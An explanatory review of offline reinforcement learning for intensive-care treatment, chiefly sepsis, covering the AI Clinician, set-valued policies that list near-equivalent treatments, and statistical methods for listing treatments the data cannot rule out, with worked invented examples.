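# Treatment policies that offer several options or abstain: offline reinforcement learning in intensive care

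## How treatment policies are learned from intensive-care records, and what goes wrong with a single answer

Offline reinforcement learning uses past records to compute a rule for a sequence of decisions, without trying anything on new patients. It suits intensive care because clinicians there make repeated decisions about the same patient, the result may show only weeks later, and the hospital's computers log much of what happens in between. The rule, called a policy, maps a patient's current condition to a treatment. A policy usually gives one treatment, but some systems return several, or return none and leave the decision to the clinician. The reasons for doing this are easiest to see in sepsis, where researchers have used much the same set-up for years.

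### Sepsis and its two contested treatments

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline. According to the review *Liberal Versus Restrictive Fluid Therapy in the Early Management of Sepsis*, between 17% and 26% of hospital patients with sepsis die, as do about 45% of those in septic shock, where the circulation also fails.

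Antibiotics treat the infection, while intravenous fluids and vasopressors keep blood moving in the meantime. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians react to computed treatment advice, explains that fluids maintain the fluid balance and that vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, maintain blood pressure. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes that fluid can restore the blood supply to the organs but also adds to the load of fluid in the body, and that vasopressors carry risks of their own. Each dose also changes the patient's condition before the clinician's next decision.

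How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and in what order, is not well settled. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), co-produced by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), rate the certainty of the evidence for each recommendation. The panel suggests giving at least 30 mL of crystalloid, a salt solution, per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.4 litres for an 80 kg person), based on low-certainty evidence. The evidence for giving fluid first, then vasopressors if the blood pressure stays low, is of very low certainty. For patients whose organs are still short of blood after the first 30 mL/kg, the panel suggests "either a liberal or a restrictive" fluid strategy, again based on low-certainty evidence.

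The review *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* reports that randomised trials have not shown liberal fluids to be superior after initial resuscitation. It also cites several studies in which patients who accumulated more fluid died more often. But sicker patients tend to get more fluid, so this association is weak evidence about the fluid's effect.

### From records to a policy

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn from hospital records how best to treat sepsis. They built their system, the AI Clinician, from 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, later rebuilt the system from its published code, and readers can follow the design step by step in their account.

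The designers first divided each stay into four-hour windows, from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, which gives at most 18 windows per patient. Each window had about 48 measurements, including age, blood pressure, laboratory values and ventilator settings. A clustering algorithm then sorted similar windows into 750 groups. Each group is a state, which represents the patient's condition in the model, and the model doesn't distinguish between patients in the same state. Two more states represent survival and death at 90 days.

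An action is the treatment in one window. The AI Clinician has five levels for fluids (none or one of four dose ranges) and five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations. An action therefore specifies a range of doses rather than an exact dose, and the ranges differ between studies. The AI Clinician's top fluid level begins at roughly half a litre in four hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses a grid whose top fluid level begins at two litres.

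The reward is the number the policy should maximize. Here it is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The obvious alternative was to reward improvements in blood pressure from one window to the next. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended their choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, by citing trials in which treatment improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation but long-term survival got worse. They added that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

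With states, actions and rewards in place, the rest is counting and arithmetic. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The estimate is the number of times this happened in the records, divided by the number of times clinicians chose a in s. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected long-run outcome of taking an action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies

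Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The algorithm starts from a random policy, computes its values, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until nothing changes. Discounting aside, these values translate directly into survival: at +100 and −100, a value of 56 means that 78% of patients live.

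The behaviour policy is the probability that the clinicians in the records chose each action in each state. With 750 discrete states, it is a simple proportion calculated from the same counts. When the state is a list of continuous measurements, no two patients match exactly, so researchers have to estimate the policy. Sun and Tang look up what clinicians did for the most similar patients, while Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, train a neural network to predict the clinician's choice.

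Komorowski and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how a policy would have performed, and reported that the AI Clinician's treatments had a higher value on average than the clinicians' own. In their 2019 reply, they also called it nowhere near ready as a medical device. Its design has lasted well as a research template. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, though Sun and Tang's own comparison favoured steps of one or two hours in some set-ups. *medR* (2026) applies the 25-action grid to the newer MIMIC-IV database. The 750 clusters have not lasted as well. Continuous states are now more common, according to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026).

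### Equally good, or too few patients to tell

The procedure ends by always picking the action with the highest value in each state. There are two different reasons to distrust this step.

One problem with recommending a single action is that several actions may be about equally good for survival. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, argue that this is likely when survival is the reward. Two doses of a drug may keep equally many patients alive although the larger one has severe side effects, and a patient may prefer the less invasive of two treatments with similar results. A reward based only on survival leaves out side effects and patient preferences, as well as cost and the availability of equipment. In such cases, a policy that returns only the top action chooses it for a difference in survival too small to matter, and whoever reads the recommendation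 doesn't learn that other actions were about as good.

The other reason is that the records may include too few patients to tell which action is better. The AI Clinician has 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action. Its designers trained it on four fifths of their admissions, with an average of about 14 windows each, or roughly 200,000 observed decisions. That averages about ten decisions per combination, but clinicians choose some actions much more often than others, so many combinations have almost no observations.

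Ji and colleagues examined cases where a learned policy recommended treatments that clinicians had rarely given. One state occurs 632 times in the training data, and its measurements are mostly normal apart from a mildly raised white blood cell count. Clinicians most often gave about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor in this state, and 148 of those patients survived and 13 died. The learned policy recommended 848 mL of fluid together with a vasopressor. Clinicians had done that six times, and all six patients survived. The notes of one patient in this state showed that she was recovering well from heart bypass surgery and that her doctors were gently removing fluid. The recommended treatment would likely have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs.

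All six patients given the aggressive treatment survived, compared with 148 of 161 (92%) given the common one. But if the two treatments were equally good, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. The calculation behind the recommendation ignores this because it treats a proportion from six patients the same as a proportion from 161. Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they examined the 100 states in which clinicians had least often chosen the recommended action. These states made up 26.2% of all transitions in the training data. On average, the recommended action had 6.4 observations per state and the most common action had 154.5. The most common action involved no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, whereas the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100.

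Rare actions often come out on top because estimates from small groups of patients are noisy, and taking the maximum picks out those that are much too high. The formula for Q then passes the error back to earlier decisions, since the value of today's action includes the maximum over tomorrow's. A system that could experiment would try the overrated action, see it fail and correct its estimate, but an offline system cannot run that test. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes the resulting tension: a policy that imitates clinicians stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while one that maximises value moves towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

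The AI Clinician was designed to avoid part of this problem by excluding any action that clinicians had taken fewer than five times in a state. Its designers' 2019 reply added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians' decisions had matched the recommendation. That is a fair answer to the charge that the system invents treatments, but in the other 237 states clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time. The minimum of five also did not exclude the treatment given to the six survivors.

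A policy may list two or three treatments without a favourite because they are equivalent or because nobody knows which is best. The list looks the same in both cases, but the clinician should respond differently. If the treatments are equivalent, the clinician can choose by side effects or cost without reducing the patient's chance of survival. If nobody knows which is best, one may be much worse than the others, so cost is a poor reason to pick it. More data would distinguish the two cases, because a list that comes from ignorance should shrink as patients are added, while a list of equivalent treatments should stay the same.

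Guideline panels already distinguish a balanced choice from a lack of evidence. Prescott and colleagues reserve "either/or" statements for treatments whose advantages and drawbacks balance, and have a separate category for questions with insufficient evidence. Guideline Central (2026), which sorted the new statements by change of status, lists the choice between liberal and restrictive fluids as "insufficient evidence" in the previous edition and "either" in the current one. The evidence on methylene blue, a rescue drug for severe shock, is still insufficient, and SCCM adds only that 69% of the panelists never or almost never use it.

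Even in the fluid example, the certainty is low, and the panel asks clinicians to decide by individual factors such as heart failure. Two strategies can do equally well on average in a trial even when one is clearly better for a particular patient.

### One state, five actions

An invented example shows both problems in one table. Suppose 811 patients were in the same state, and the only decision for each was which of five treatments to give. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, a treatment's estimated action value is the share of patients given it who survived.

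| Action | Patients | Survivors | Estimated value | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 49% |
| B | 300 | 234 | 0.78 | 37% |
| C | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 12% |
| D | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 1% |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| All | 811 | 633 | 0.78 | 100% |

Under the clinicians' choices, 633 of 811 patients survived, an average of 0.78. A policy that ignores the number of patients behind each estimate recommends E, because all three patients who received it survived. If E were no better than average, there would still be a 47% chance of all three surviving. A standard 95% interval for E's true survival rate runs from 0.29 to 1.00, so E may be the best of the five or by far the worst. D's estimate of 0.75 is close to the average, but its interval runs from 0.35 to 0.97, which makes it too uncertain to be much use to a clinician.

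The estimates for A and B are based on 700 patients and differ by two points, but the data are compatible with anything from B being four points better to A being eight points better. Treating them as equivalent requires a judgement about how large a loss is acceptable for patients, which cannot be read from the table. C is ten points below A and is probably worse.

The simplest repair is to bar rare actions. The AI Clinician's minimum of five would exclude E. Sun and Tang use a common variant that masks every action whose probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold, and a threshold of 5% would exclude D as well. Either way, the policy now recommends A, which is sensible. But it still gives only one answer, which doesn't show that B is nearly as good or that nobody has found out how good D and E are. A rare action can also easily pass a fixed minimum. If two more patients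 had survived on D, it would have eight survivors out of eight and would win under the minimum of five.

The table also depends on the assumption that patients who received A resemble those who received E, which real records do not guarantee. Ji and colleagues explain that if doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively and the model does not account for how sick they are, treatment is correlated with death and "never treat" looks like a good policy. Offering more options or adding more patients does not fix this problem.

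Researchers have proposed four alternatives to the single answer to address the two problems that the table shows. A system can list every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best, which is meant for pairs like A and B. It can list every treatment that the data cannot rule out as the best, so D and E may stay on the list because very few patients have received them. It can leave the decision to the clinician when its recommendation is unlikely to improve on what the clinician would do. Or it can warn only against the treatments most likely to do harm, without trying to find the best one.

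## The case for listing every treatment that is nearly as good as the best

Actions A and B in the invented table differ by only two survivors per hundred patients, so side effects or cost might reasonably determine the choice between them. Tang and colleagues propose leaving that choice to people by using a set-valued policy, which returns a non-empty set of actions in each state instead of a single action. The computer removes the actions that lower survival too much, and the clinician and patient choose among the rest based on considerations that the reward leaves out.

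An alternative is to include side effects and costs in the reward. This requires deciding how much survival a patient would give up for benefits such as a milder treatment, and patients will differ. Listing every treatment that is nearly as good as the best requires choosing only one number, the largest loss of survival that is too small to matter, though that choice is also hard.

### Where the idea comes from

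Set-valued policies existed before anyone used them in intensive care. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014, first appeared in 2011), Milani Fard and Pineau argued that doctors would resist a system that gives one command and leaves no room for their judgement. They worked out how to build sets of actions that are nearly equally good, but left building sets from sparse data to future work.

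Their medical example used a randomised trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression, who could go through up to four treatment steps. The state was the step plus one of four bands of symptom severity, there were 19 treatments, and the value was the chance of remission. For patients in the mildest band at the second step, a margin of 1% of the best value gave cognitive therapy alone. A margin of 1.5% added the antidepressant sertraline. Widening the margin to 2%, a change of at most half a percentage point of remission, doubled the list to four treatments. The trial cannot measure remission that finely, because even with 1,000 patients on one treatment, chance alone can shift the estimated remission rate by nearly three points either way.

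Milani Fard and Pineau also tested sets on people, using players recruited online rather than doctors. Each player had ten clicks to find as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as possible. Some played unaided, and others saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a 10% margin. The experiment had seven target words, but only four attracted enough players. For "marriage", players with hints found 2.63 pages on average, compared with 1.94 for those without. The gains for "military" and "book" were also statistically significant, and for all three words the aided players beat the computer playing alone. For "animal", where the computer played poorly, the hints made no clear difference. No group saw only the computer's top choice, so the result doesn't show whether players benefited from having several options or would have done as well with a single hint.

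Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) proposed a different method in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, for cases where the data do include the side effect. For each outcome, a clinician states the smallest difference that would justify changing treatment. If one of two treatments is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other, the rule recommends it alone. Otherwise, it recommends both.

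They applied this to 295 patients with schizophrenia who had stopped an earlier drug because of side effects. Compared with the alternatives, olanzapine improved symptoms by about 6.5 percentile points for a typical patient and worsened body mass index by about 8. Both differences exceeded the chosen threshold of 5, so the rule returned both options for every patient. Each option is clearly better on one outcome, so the patient has to choose between symptoms and weight. The rule also returns both treatments when neither outcome differs by enough to matter, and a clinician would have to look at the estimates to tell the two cases apart.

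*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) computes policies for all preference functions at once, so that people who weigh the outcomes differently can each use the policy that fits. Both methods need the competing outcome in the data. A set of near-best treatments based on survival alone doesn't, which is an advantage when the choice depends on something nobody recorded.

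### The worst case and the margin

It is harder to say how good a set-valued policy is, because the result depends on which action the clinician picks. Milani Fard and Pineau assume the worst pick every time, and Tang and colleagues do the same. Write π(s) for the set of actions listed in state s. The worst-case values are

V_π(s) = min Q_π(s, a), over the actions a in π(s)

Q_π(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V_π(s′)]

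The second line has the same form as the ordinary action value, but it assumes the worst action on the list at every later step instead of the best action. With this worst-case assumption, the guarantee holds whichever listed actions clinicians choose, and for whatever reason.

The guarantee itself compares the worst-case value with V*(s), the best value that any policy could achieve from that state:

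V_π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s), in every state s

The margin ζ (zeta) is the fraction of the best value that the designer is willing to lose. At ζ = 0.05, a clinician who always chooses from the sets should keep at least 95% of the best value, even when making the worst choices the sets allow.

Tang and colleagues set the allowed loss as a proportion of the best value in each state, because a fixed loss that is harmless in a mild state may be devastating in a severe one. Suppose the best value is 90 in a mild state and 20 in a severe one. A 5% margin allows losses of 4.5 and 1. A fixed margin of 4.5 would allow the sicker patient to lose more than a fifth of the best achievable value. Milani Fard and Pineau also used a proportional margin, but they chose it because it made the derivations cleaner.

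The medical argument looks weaker if one counts deaths. If the value is the chance of survival, as in the invented table, the proportional margin allows a patient with a 98% chance to lose 4.9 percentage points, but a patient with a 40% chance to lose only 2. The first patient's risk of dying rises from 2% to 6.9%, which few doctors would call negligible. A fixed margin would at least allow the same added risk of death for both patients.

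A proportional margin also depends on where zero falls on the scale. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, a patient with a 98% chance of survival has a value of 96, and a 5% margin lets the risk of dying rise to 4.4%, instead of 6.9% when death counts as 0. A patient with a 50% chance of survival has a value of zero and therefore no margin.

### Small losses add up

The sets can't be built simply by listing every action with Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s), where Q* is the ordinary action value of the best policy. Q* is accurate only if every later decision is the best possible, and a clinician who gets a list at every step may choose something slightly worse each time.

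A sepsis patient's record covers up to 18 decisions. Setting ζ = 0.05 was supposed to guarantee 95% of the best value. But if each decision can reduce the value by 5%, this construction guarantees 95% after one decision, about 90% after two, and only about 40% (0.95 to the power 18) after all 18. The value falls that far only if the clinician chooses the worst listed action at every step and each choice loses the full 5%. Most clinicians would do much better.

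Tang and colleagues saw the problem in a simulated maze, where an agent has to find a path across a grid. For margins between 0 and 0.04, simple thresholding violated its intended limit but produced only slightly larger sets.

A good rule for dividing the 5% allowance over the 18 steps has to take account of what the later sets contain. An even split would leave about 0.28% per step, which would exclude most alternatives and waste part of the allowance wherever only one treatment makes sense.

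### Two rules that allow for later choices

The conservative rule, which goes back to Milani Fard and Pineau, assumes that later decisions will use up the whole margin. It keeps an action only if

Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × (1 − ζ) × V*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

This rule always respects the margin, but it works badly when the only reward comes at the end. At any step where the patient can neither die nor go home, the reward R(s′) is zero, so the factor (1 − ζ) appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. An action then passes only if it ties exactly with the best. For most of a sepsis stay, the rule would return a single treatment however large the margin. In the maze, it returned no near-equivalent actions.

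Tang and colleagues' own rule, which they call near-greedy, uses the worst-case value of the sets themselves:

π(s) = all actions a with Q_π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

A hypothetical example with two decisions shows how the rules differ. The clinician first chooses treatment X, Y or Z, and each leads to a state with its own list of later treatments. The value is the chance of survival, and the margin is 5%. The best possible value is 0.80, so a first treatment must have a value of at least 0.76 to be listed.

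| First treatment | Survival with the best later choice | Survival with the worst listed later choice | Simple threshold on Q* | Conservative | Near-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.78 | kept | kept | kept |
| Y | 0.77 | 0.77 | kept | dropped | kept |
| Z | 0.77 | 0.75 | kept | dropped | dropped |

Simple thresholding does not distinguish Y from Z. The only problem with Z is that the list after it includes a weaker treatment, and Z followed by that treatment yields 0.75. The near-greedy rule accounts for this and drops Z. The conservative rule also drops Y, because it reduces Y's value of 0.77 by 5% to allow for later losses. Those losses cannot happen, since only one treatment follows Y.

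The near-greedy rule gives later decisions first use of the allowance, and earlier decisions get what is left. If the lists near the end of a stay are long, those at the beginning may have to be short, even though early treatment is not inherently less flexible.

Laber and colleagues handled later decisions in nearly the opposite way, keeping an early treatment if at least one permitted rule for later treatment would make it a reasonable choice. In their schizophrenia data, this meant considering 61,659 possible rules. Their approach preserves as much choice as possible, rather than giving a guarantee about the result as the near-greedy lists do.

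### Learning the sets, and when the guarantee holds

Milani Fard and Pineau found their sets by searching through combinations of actions, and the search time grows exponentially. On the depression problem, which has 304 state-action pairs, the search took 1.4 seconds at a margin of zero and nearly two minutes at 2%. The sepsis model has 18,750 pairs. The search also requires the transition probabilities T.

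Tang and colleagues' algorithm needs no such model and learns directly from recorded transitions. It does need V* as an input, which ordinary Q-learning can estimate first. All the worst-case action values start at zero. The algorithm then takes one transition at a time, in which action a in state s led to reward r and next state s′, and does the following:

1. It lists every action in s′ whose current estimated value is at least (1 − ζ) × V*(s′).
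2. If the list has at least one action, it computes r plus γ times the lowest value on the list.
3. If the list is empty, it computes r plus γ times the highest value of any action in s′.
4. It moves the estimate for a in s part of the way towards the result.

With ζ = 0 and accurate values, this amounts to ordinary Q-learning. With a larger margin, an action has a lower value if it could be followed by a bad choice in s′.

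Tang and colleagues prove that the near-greedy sets exist and are unique if no state can recur and no reward is negative. They build the sets backwards from the end. Suppose that in every later state, even the worst listed choices keep at least (1 − ζ) of the best value. The best action in the current state then also keeps at least (1 − ζ) of its own value, because its immediate reward is not reduced and the rest loses at most a fraction ζ. It therefore always passes the test, so no list is empty. The algorithm converges to these sets under the same conditions and the usual technical requirements of Q-learning.

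If states can recur, there may be no consistent list. Tang and colleagues' counterexample has two states, which one can think of as one step and two steps from discharge, with best values of 1 and 0.9. The margin is 0.2, so an action in the first state needs a value of at least 0.8 to be listed. One action there sends the patient back a step. If the list leaves it out, the patient goes back only once and the action is worth 0.81, so it should be listed. If the list includes it, the worst case is a clinician who picks it every time. The patient is then never discharged, so the action is worth 0 and shouldn't be listed.

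The method can still work in such cases. On a simulated chain of five states with some backward steps, the sets stopped changing when the margin was at most 0.1, but not when it was 0.2. A discount factor close to 1 also made the results unstable, because worst-case outcomes further in the future then count for more.

A rule that lists every action whose value is at least 95% of the best value fails when the best value is negative. If the best value in a state is −40, the threshold is −38, and even the best action falls below it.

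The sepsis model violates both of the theorem's conditions. Its 750 states don't record time, so a patient can return to an earlier state, and death has a reward of −100. Its discount factor is 0.99, close to the range that caused problems in the simulations. For states with a negative best value, Tang and colleagues had the algorithm use only the single best action in its calculations. They report that the estimates settled after training on a million randomly drawn stays, which is reassuring about the computation, but the theorem does not cover the result.

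They suggest adding the time step to the state, since a patient cannot return to an earlier hour. With 18 time steps, the 750 states would become 13,500, and the 25 actions would bring the total to 337,500 state-action pairs. Their training data hold at most about 264,000 decisions, fewer than one per pair, so nobody could estimate the values to which the guarantee would apply.

### What the sepsis experiment found

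Tang and colleagues used data on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, 2,883 of whom died, and trained on 70% of the full group. On the advice of a critical care physician, they redefined the fluid levels to match the volumes clinicians order, with a top level of more than two litres in four hours. They also applied the AI Clinician's filter, which keeps an action in a state only if clinicians used it there at least five times. If no action reached five uses, they kept the most frequent one, so a rarely visited state has few treatments to list.

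At ζ = 0.05, half the states had more than one action. On average, states with a better outlook had longer lists.

Tang and colleagues used two estimators of how patients would have fared. The doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcomes with a reweighting of the recorded stays. The weighted version gives less variable estimates but adds some bias. The values run from −100 to +100.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
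|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with ζ = 0.05 | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The clinicians' treatment had an observed value of 73.1. Ignoring discounting, that corresponds to about 87% survival, compared with roughly 92% to 95% for the sets and 96% for the single best action. Tang and colleagues caution that current off-policy evaluation methods are limited, and they were more interested in whether the sets looked sensible.

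The two estimates differ on how much is lost by allowing a choice. Tang and colleagues describe the loss as about 5–8%, close to the margin, but their figures work out at 8.0% by the first method and 2.7% by the second. Both figures are for a policy that spreads 99% of its probability over the listed actions, and a clinician who always picked the weakest would do worse. By the first method, even this mixed choice loses more than the 5% that the margin allows.

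A critical care physician who co-wrote the paper helped interpret the lists. Most listed treatments were fluids alone, and the lists often treated neighbouring volumes as equivalent. When patients got little fluid, neighbouring doses of vasopressor often appeared together. The differences in volume were large enough to matter clinically, and the team thought the groupings made sense for some patients but not all. Some lists included a lower and a higher dose but not the one in between, partly because the count filter had removed it.

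The oddest finding was that very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor counted as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. That may be right, but the model may also have put different patients in the same state. If some were well enough to need no treatment and others were so ill that they got the maximum, their recorded outcomes could look alike even though neither group would have done well on the other's treatment. Some of these combinations may also be rare enough for chance to explain the similarity. A clinician who is offered both no treatment and the maximum should probably distrust the model for that patient before choosing between them by side effects.

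### Listing whole strategies

A list of actions for each step doesn't show the clinician which choices belong together. A doctor might begin with fluids, switch to vasopressors four hours later, and follow neither plan through. *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL* (Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2020) instead offers several complete policies for treating hypotension, or low blood pressure. The study used 10,142 intensive-care stays with at least three readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. Every hour, the model chooses among 20 combinations of fluids and vasopressors.

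SODA-RL first estimates the behaviour policy from the 100 most similar recorded states and bars any action whose probability falls below a threshold. It then searches for a group of policies that are each close to what clinicians do but differ from one another, with a weight, λ, setting how much the differences count. The search doesn't use a reward. Futoma and colleagues used a reward based on blood pressure and urine output only to evaluate the finished policies, whose estimated value was roughly the same as the clinicians'.

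Futoma and colleagues argue that the variation among clinicians is mostly safe, because doctors tend to treat conservatively, and that each of the different strategies is worth showing. Their lists therefore contain plausible strategies that are not necessarily close to the best. Tang and colleagues considered a related approach, which starts from policies that give each action a probability. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (2019), for example, describes a way to find distinct policies that all perform well. Turning such a policy into a list requires a cut-off on the probabilities, which doesn't limit how far the patient's chance of survival may fall.

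Futoma and colleagues' lists may also mix equally effective strategies with ones that cannot be distinguished using the available data. Later work on hypotension has the same problem. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) sorted the decisions of 11,739 patients into 33 groups, with four possible treatments in each, and found that its three evaluation policies scored about the same. The groups ranged in size from 13 to 117,730 decisions. Thirteen decisions could be too few to reveal a real difference between four treatments.

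### The margin applied to the five actions

The invented table of five actions has only one decision, so there are no later choices to account for and the near-greedy rule just compares each action's value with a threshold. The count filter removes E because only three patients received it. The best remaining value is A's 0.80, so the threshold at ζ = 0.05 is 0.76. The rule lists A (0.80) and B (0.78), which is the answer a clinician would want, and excludes D, which is 0.01 below the threshold.

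Without the filter, E's 1.00 becomes the best value and the threshold rises to 0.95, so the rule lists only E. The overrated action ranks first and also removes the good alternatives from the list.

The filter does not remove this danger. If one more of D's eight patients had survived, D's value would have been 0.875 and the threshold 0.83, so the rule would have listed D alone and excluded two treatments whose results are based on 700 patients.

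If A's 0.80 came from eight survivors out of ten, the rule would still list A and B, just as it does with 400 patients on A. Once an action has passed the filter, the rule ignores how many patients received it. The margin reflects how much survival someone is willing to give up for a choice of treatments. It doesn't measure how well the values it compares are known.

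## The case for listing every treatment the data cannot rule out

One way to account for the number of patients is to keep a treatment on the list until the records show that another one is better. The list then grows as the number of patients falls, and with no patients it contains every treatment.

If the value of the top-ranked treatment is very uncertain, many others may be just as good, and listing them gives the clinician more choice where the advice is weakest. The hard part is deciding when the records are enough evidence that one treatment is better. That requires a measure of how far each estimate could be off, and some common measures are unreliable for small groups of patients.

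### Accepted, rejected or never observed

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, built such a system from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. They sorted four-hour windows into 200 states and combined five levels of fluid with six of vasopressor to get 30 actions. The 335,703 recorded decisions average about 56 for each of the 6,000 state-action pairs, compared with about ten in the AI Clinician.

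Coarser states are more likely to mix very sick patients with less sick ones, which makes treatment look harmful. To limit this, Liu and colleagues condensed the measurements and the last 12 hours of treatment into five numbers chosen to track severity, treatment and death, then grouped patients by those numbers. With this grouping, patients with and without septic shock in the same state had received more similar vasopressor doses, though some mixing remained.

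To see how certain the action values were, they used the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by resampling its data. They drew patients at random with replacement, so some appeared several times in the new dataset and others not at all, and then relearned every action value. They did this 100 times. If an action's value varies widely between runs, it depends heavily on a few patients.

The system recommends the action with the highest value and compares the others with it. It rejects those that are significantly worse at 99% confidence, marks as unobserved any that clinicians never took in that state, and accepts the rest. In one state, it recommended 500 to 960 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. Coloured charts show the accepted, rejected and unobserved levels of each drug over time. Each action combines a fluid level with a vasopressor level, but the charts show the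 two drugs separately, and each level takes the result of its combination with the lowest p-value. A fluid level can therefore appear as rejected even if it would be accepted with a different vasopressor dose.

The unobserved category improves on a single recommendation, because nobody can estimate the effect of an untried treatment from these records. But a treatment leaves the category after a single recorded use.

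The system rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' actions. When Liu and colleagues tried a reward that counted changes in the predicted risk of death every four hours, it rejected 64.0%. The statistical test is a more likely explanation for these rates than poor decisions by doctors. If the rejections were correct, doctors in intensive care would be choosing a demonstrably inferior treatment in about two decisions out of three. That would be very surprising for sepsis, where randomised trials have struggled to show a difference between liberal and restrictive use of fluids.

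### A hundred replicates are not a hundred patients

Liu and colleagues used a one-sided Wilcoxon rank-sum test, corrected for multiple comparisons, to compare the 100 bootstrap values of an action with the 100 of the recommended action. The test ranks both groups of values together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. It assumes that each value is a separate observation, but a computer can generate any number of bootstrap values without data from new patients.

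In the invented table, action B's survival rate is two points lower than action A's, and the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. An ordinary one-sided test on the patients gives p = 0.26, which is no evidence that B is worse. In a bootstrap, A has the higher survival rate in about 74% of runs. The rank-sum test would typically give a p-value of about 0.04 with ten runs and a few billionths with 100, even though every run draws on the same 700 patients.

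With 100 runs, a gap of about 0.4 standard errors is usually enough to reject an action, even after correcting for the 29 comparisons in a state. A test on the patients with the same correction would need a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. So the 99% confidence applies to the averages of the runs, which would almost always differ with enough runs. The 69.9% figure doesn't measure how often clinicians were wrong, and a test that reflected the number of patients might reject far fewer of their decisions.

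A better use of the same 100 runs is to count how often each action wins. B beats A in about 26% of runs, and more runs would only make that estimate more precise. A rule that rejected an action when it won fewer than 1% of runs would keep B.

Liu and colleagues point out that the bootstrap can't detect biases or chance patterns in the original data, because they carry over into every resampled dataset.

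### Comparing the best case with the worst

Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, propose a rule based on intervals. For a patient with measurements x, each treatment a gets a lower bound ℓ(x, a) and an upper bound u(x, a) on its average outcome in such patients. The rule finds the highest lower bound and keeps every treatment whose upper bound reaches it:

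u(x, a) ≥ max ℓ(x, a′), over all treatments a′

The greatest-lower-bound rule removes a treatment only if its best plausible result is worse than the worst plausible result of another treatment.

Listing every treatment the data cannot rule out is meant to provide statistical coverage, the probability that the list contains at least one best treatment. Suppose each upper or lower bound on a treatment's value has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Let a\* be a best treatment and b the treatment with the highest lower bound. The rule drops a\* only if the upper bound of a\* is below the lower bound of b. Since a\* is at least as good as b, this requires the upper bound of a\* to be too low or the lower bound of b to be too high. Each has a 2.5% chance, so a\* stays on the list at least 95% of the time. If the bounds are valid for every kind of patient, the 95% guarantee also holds for each kind,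 not only on average over all patients.

Even if each lower bound has a 2.5% chance of being too high, the chance for b's bound can be larger, because b is chosen for having the highest lower bound and a bound that is too high is more likely to be the highest. With 25 treatments, the chance that at least one lower bound is too high could be as large as 62.5%. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues suggest choosing b on a separate part of the data, which removes this problem but leaves fewer patients for calculating the bounds.

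Zheng and Jin (2026) analyse a closely related problem in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*. A decision-maker has a range of likely outcomes for each treatment and picks the treatment with the best worst case. Even if each range contains its own treatment's outcome 90% of the time, the range for the chosen treatment may contain its outcome less often. They propose calibrating the ranges directly for the chosen treatment, and test this on simulated data and an email-marketing experiment.

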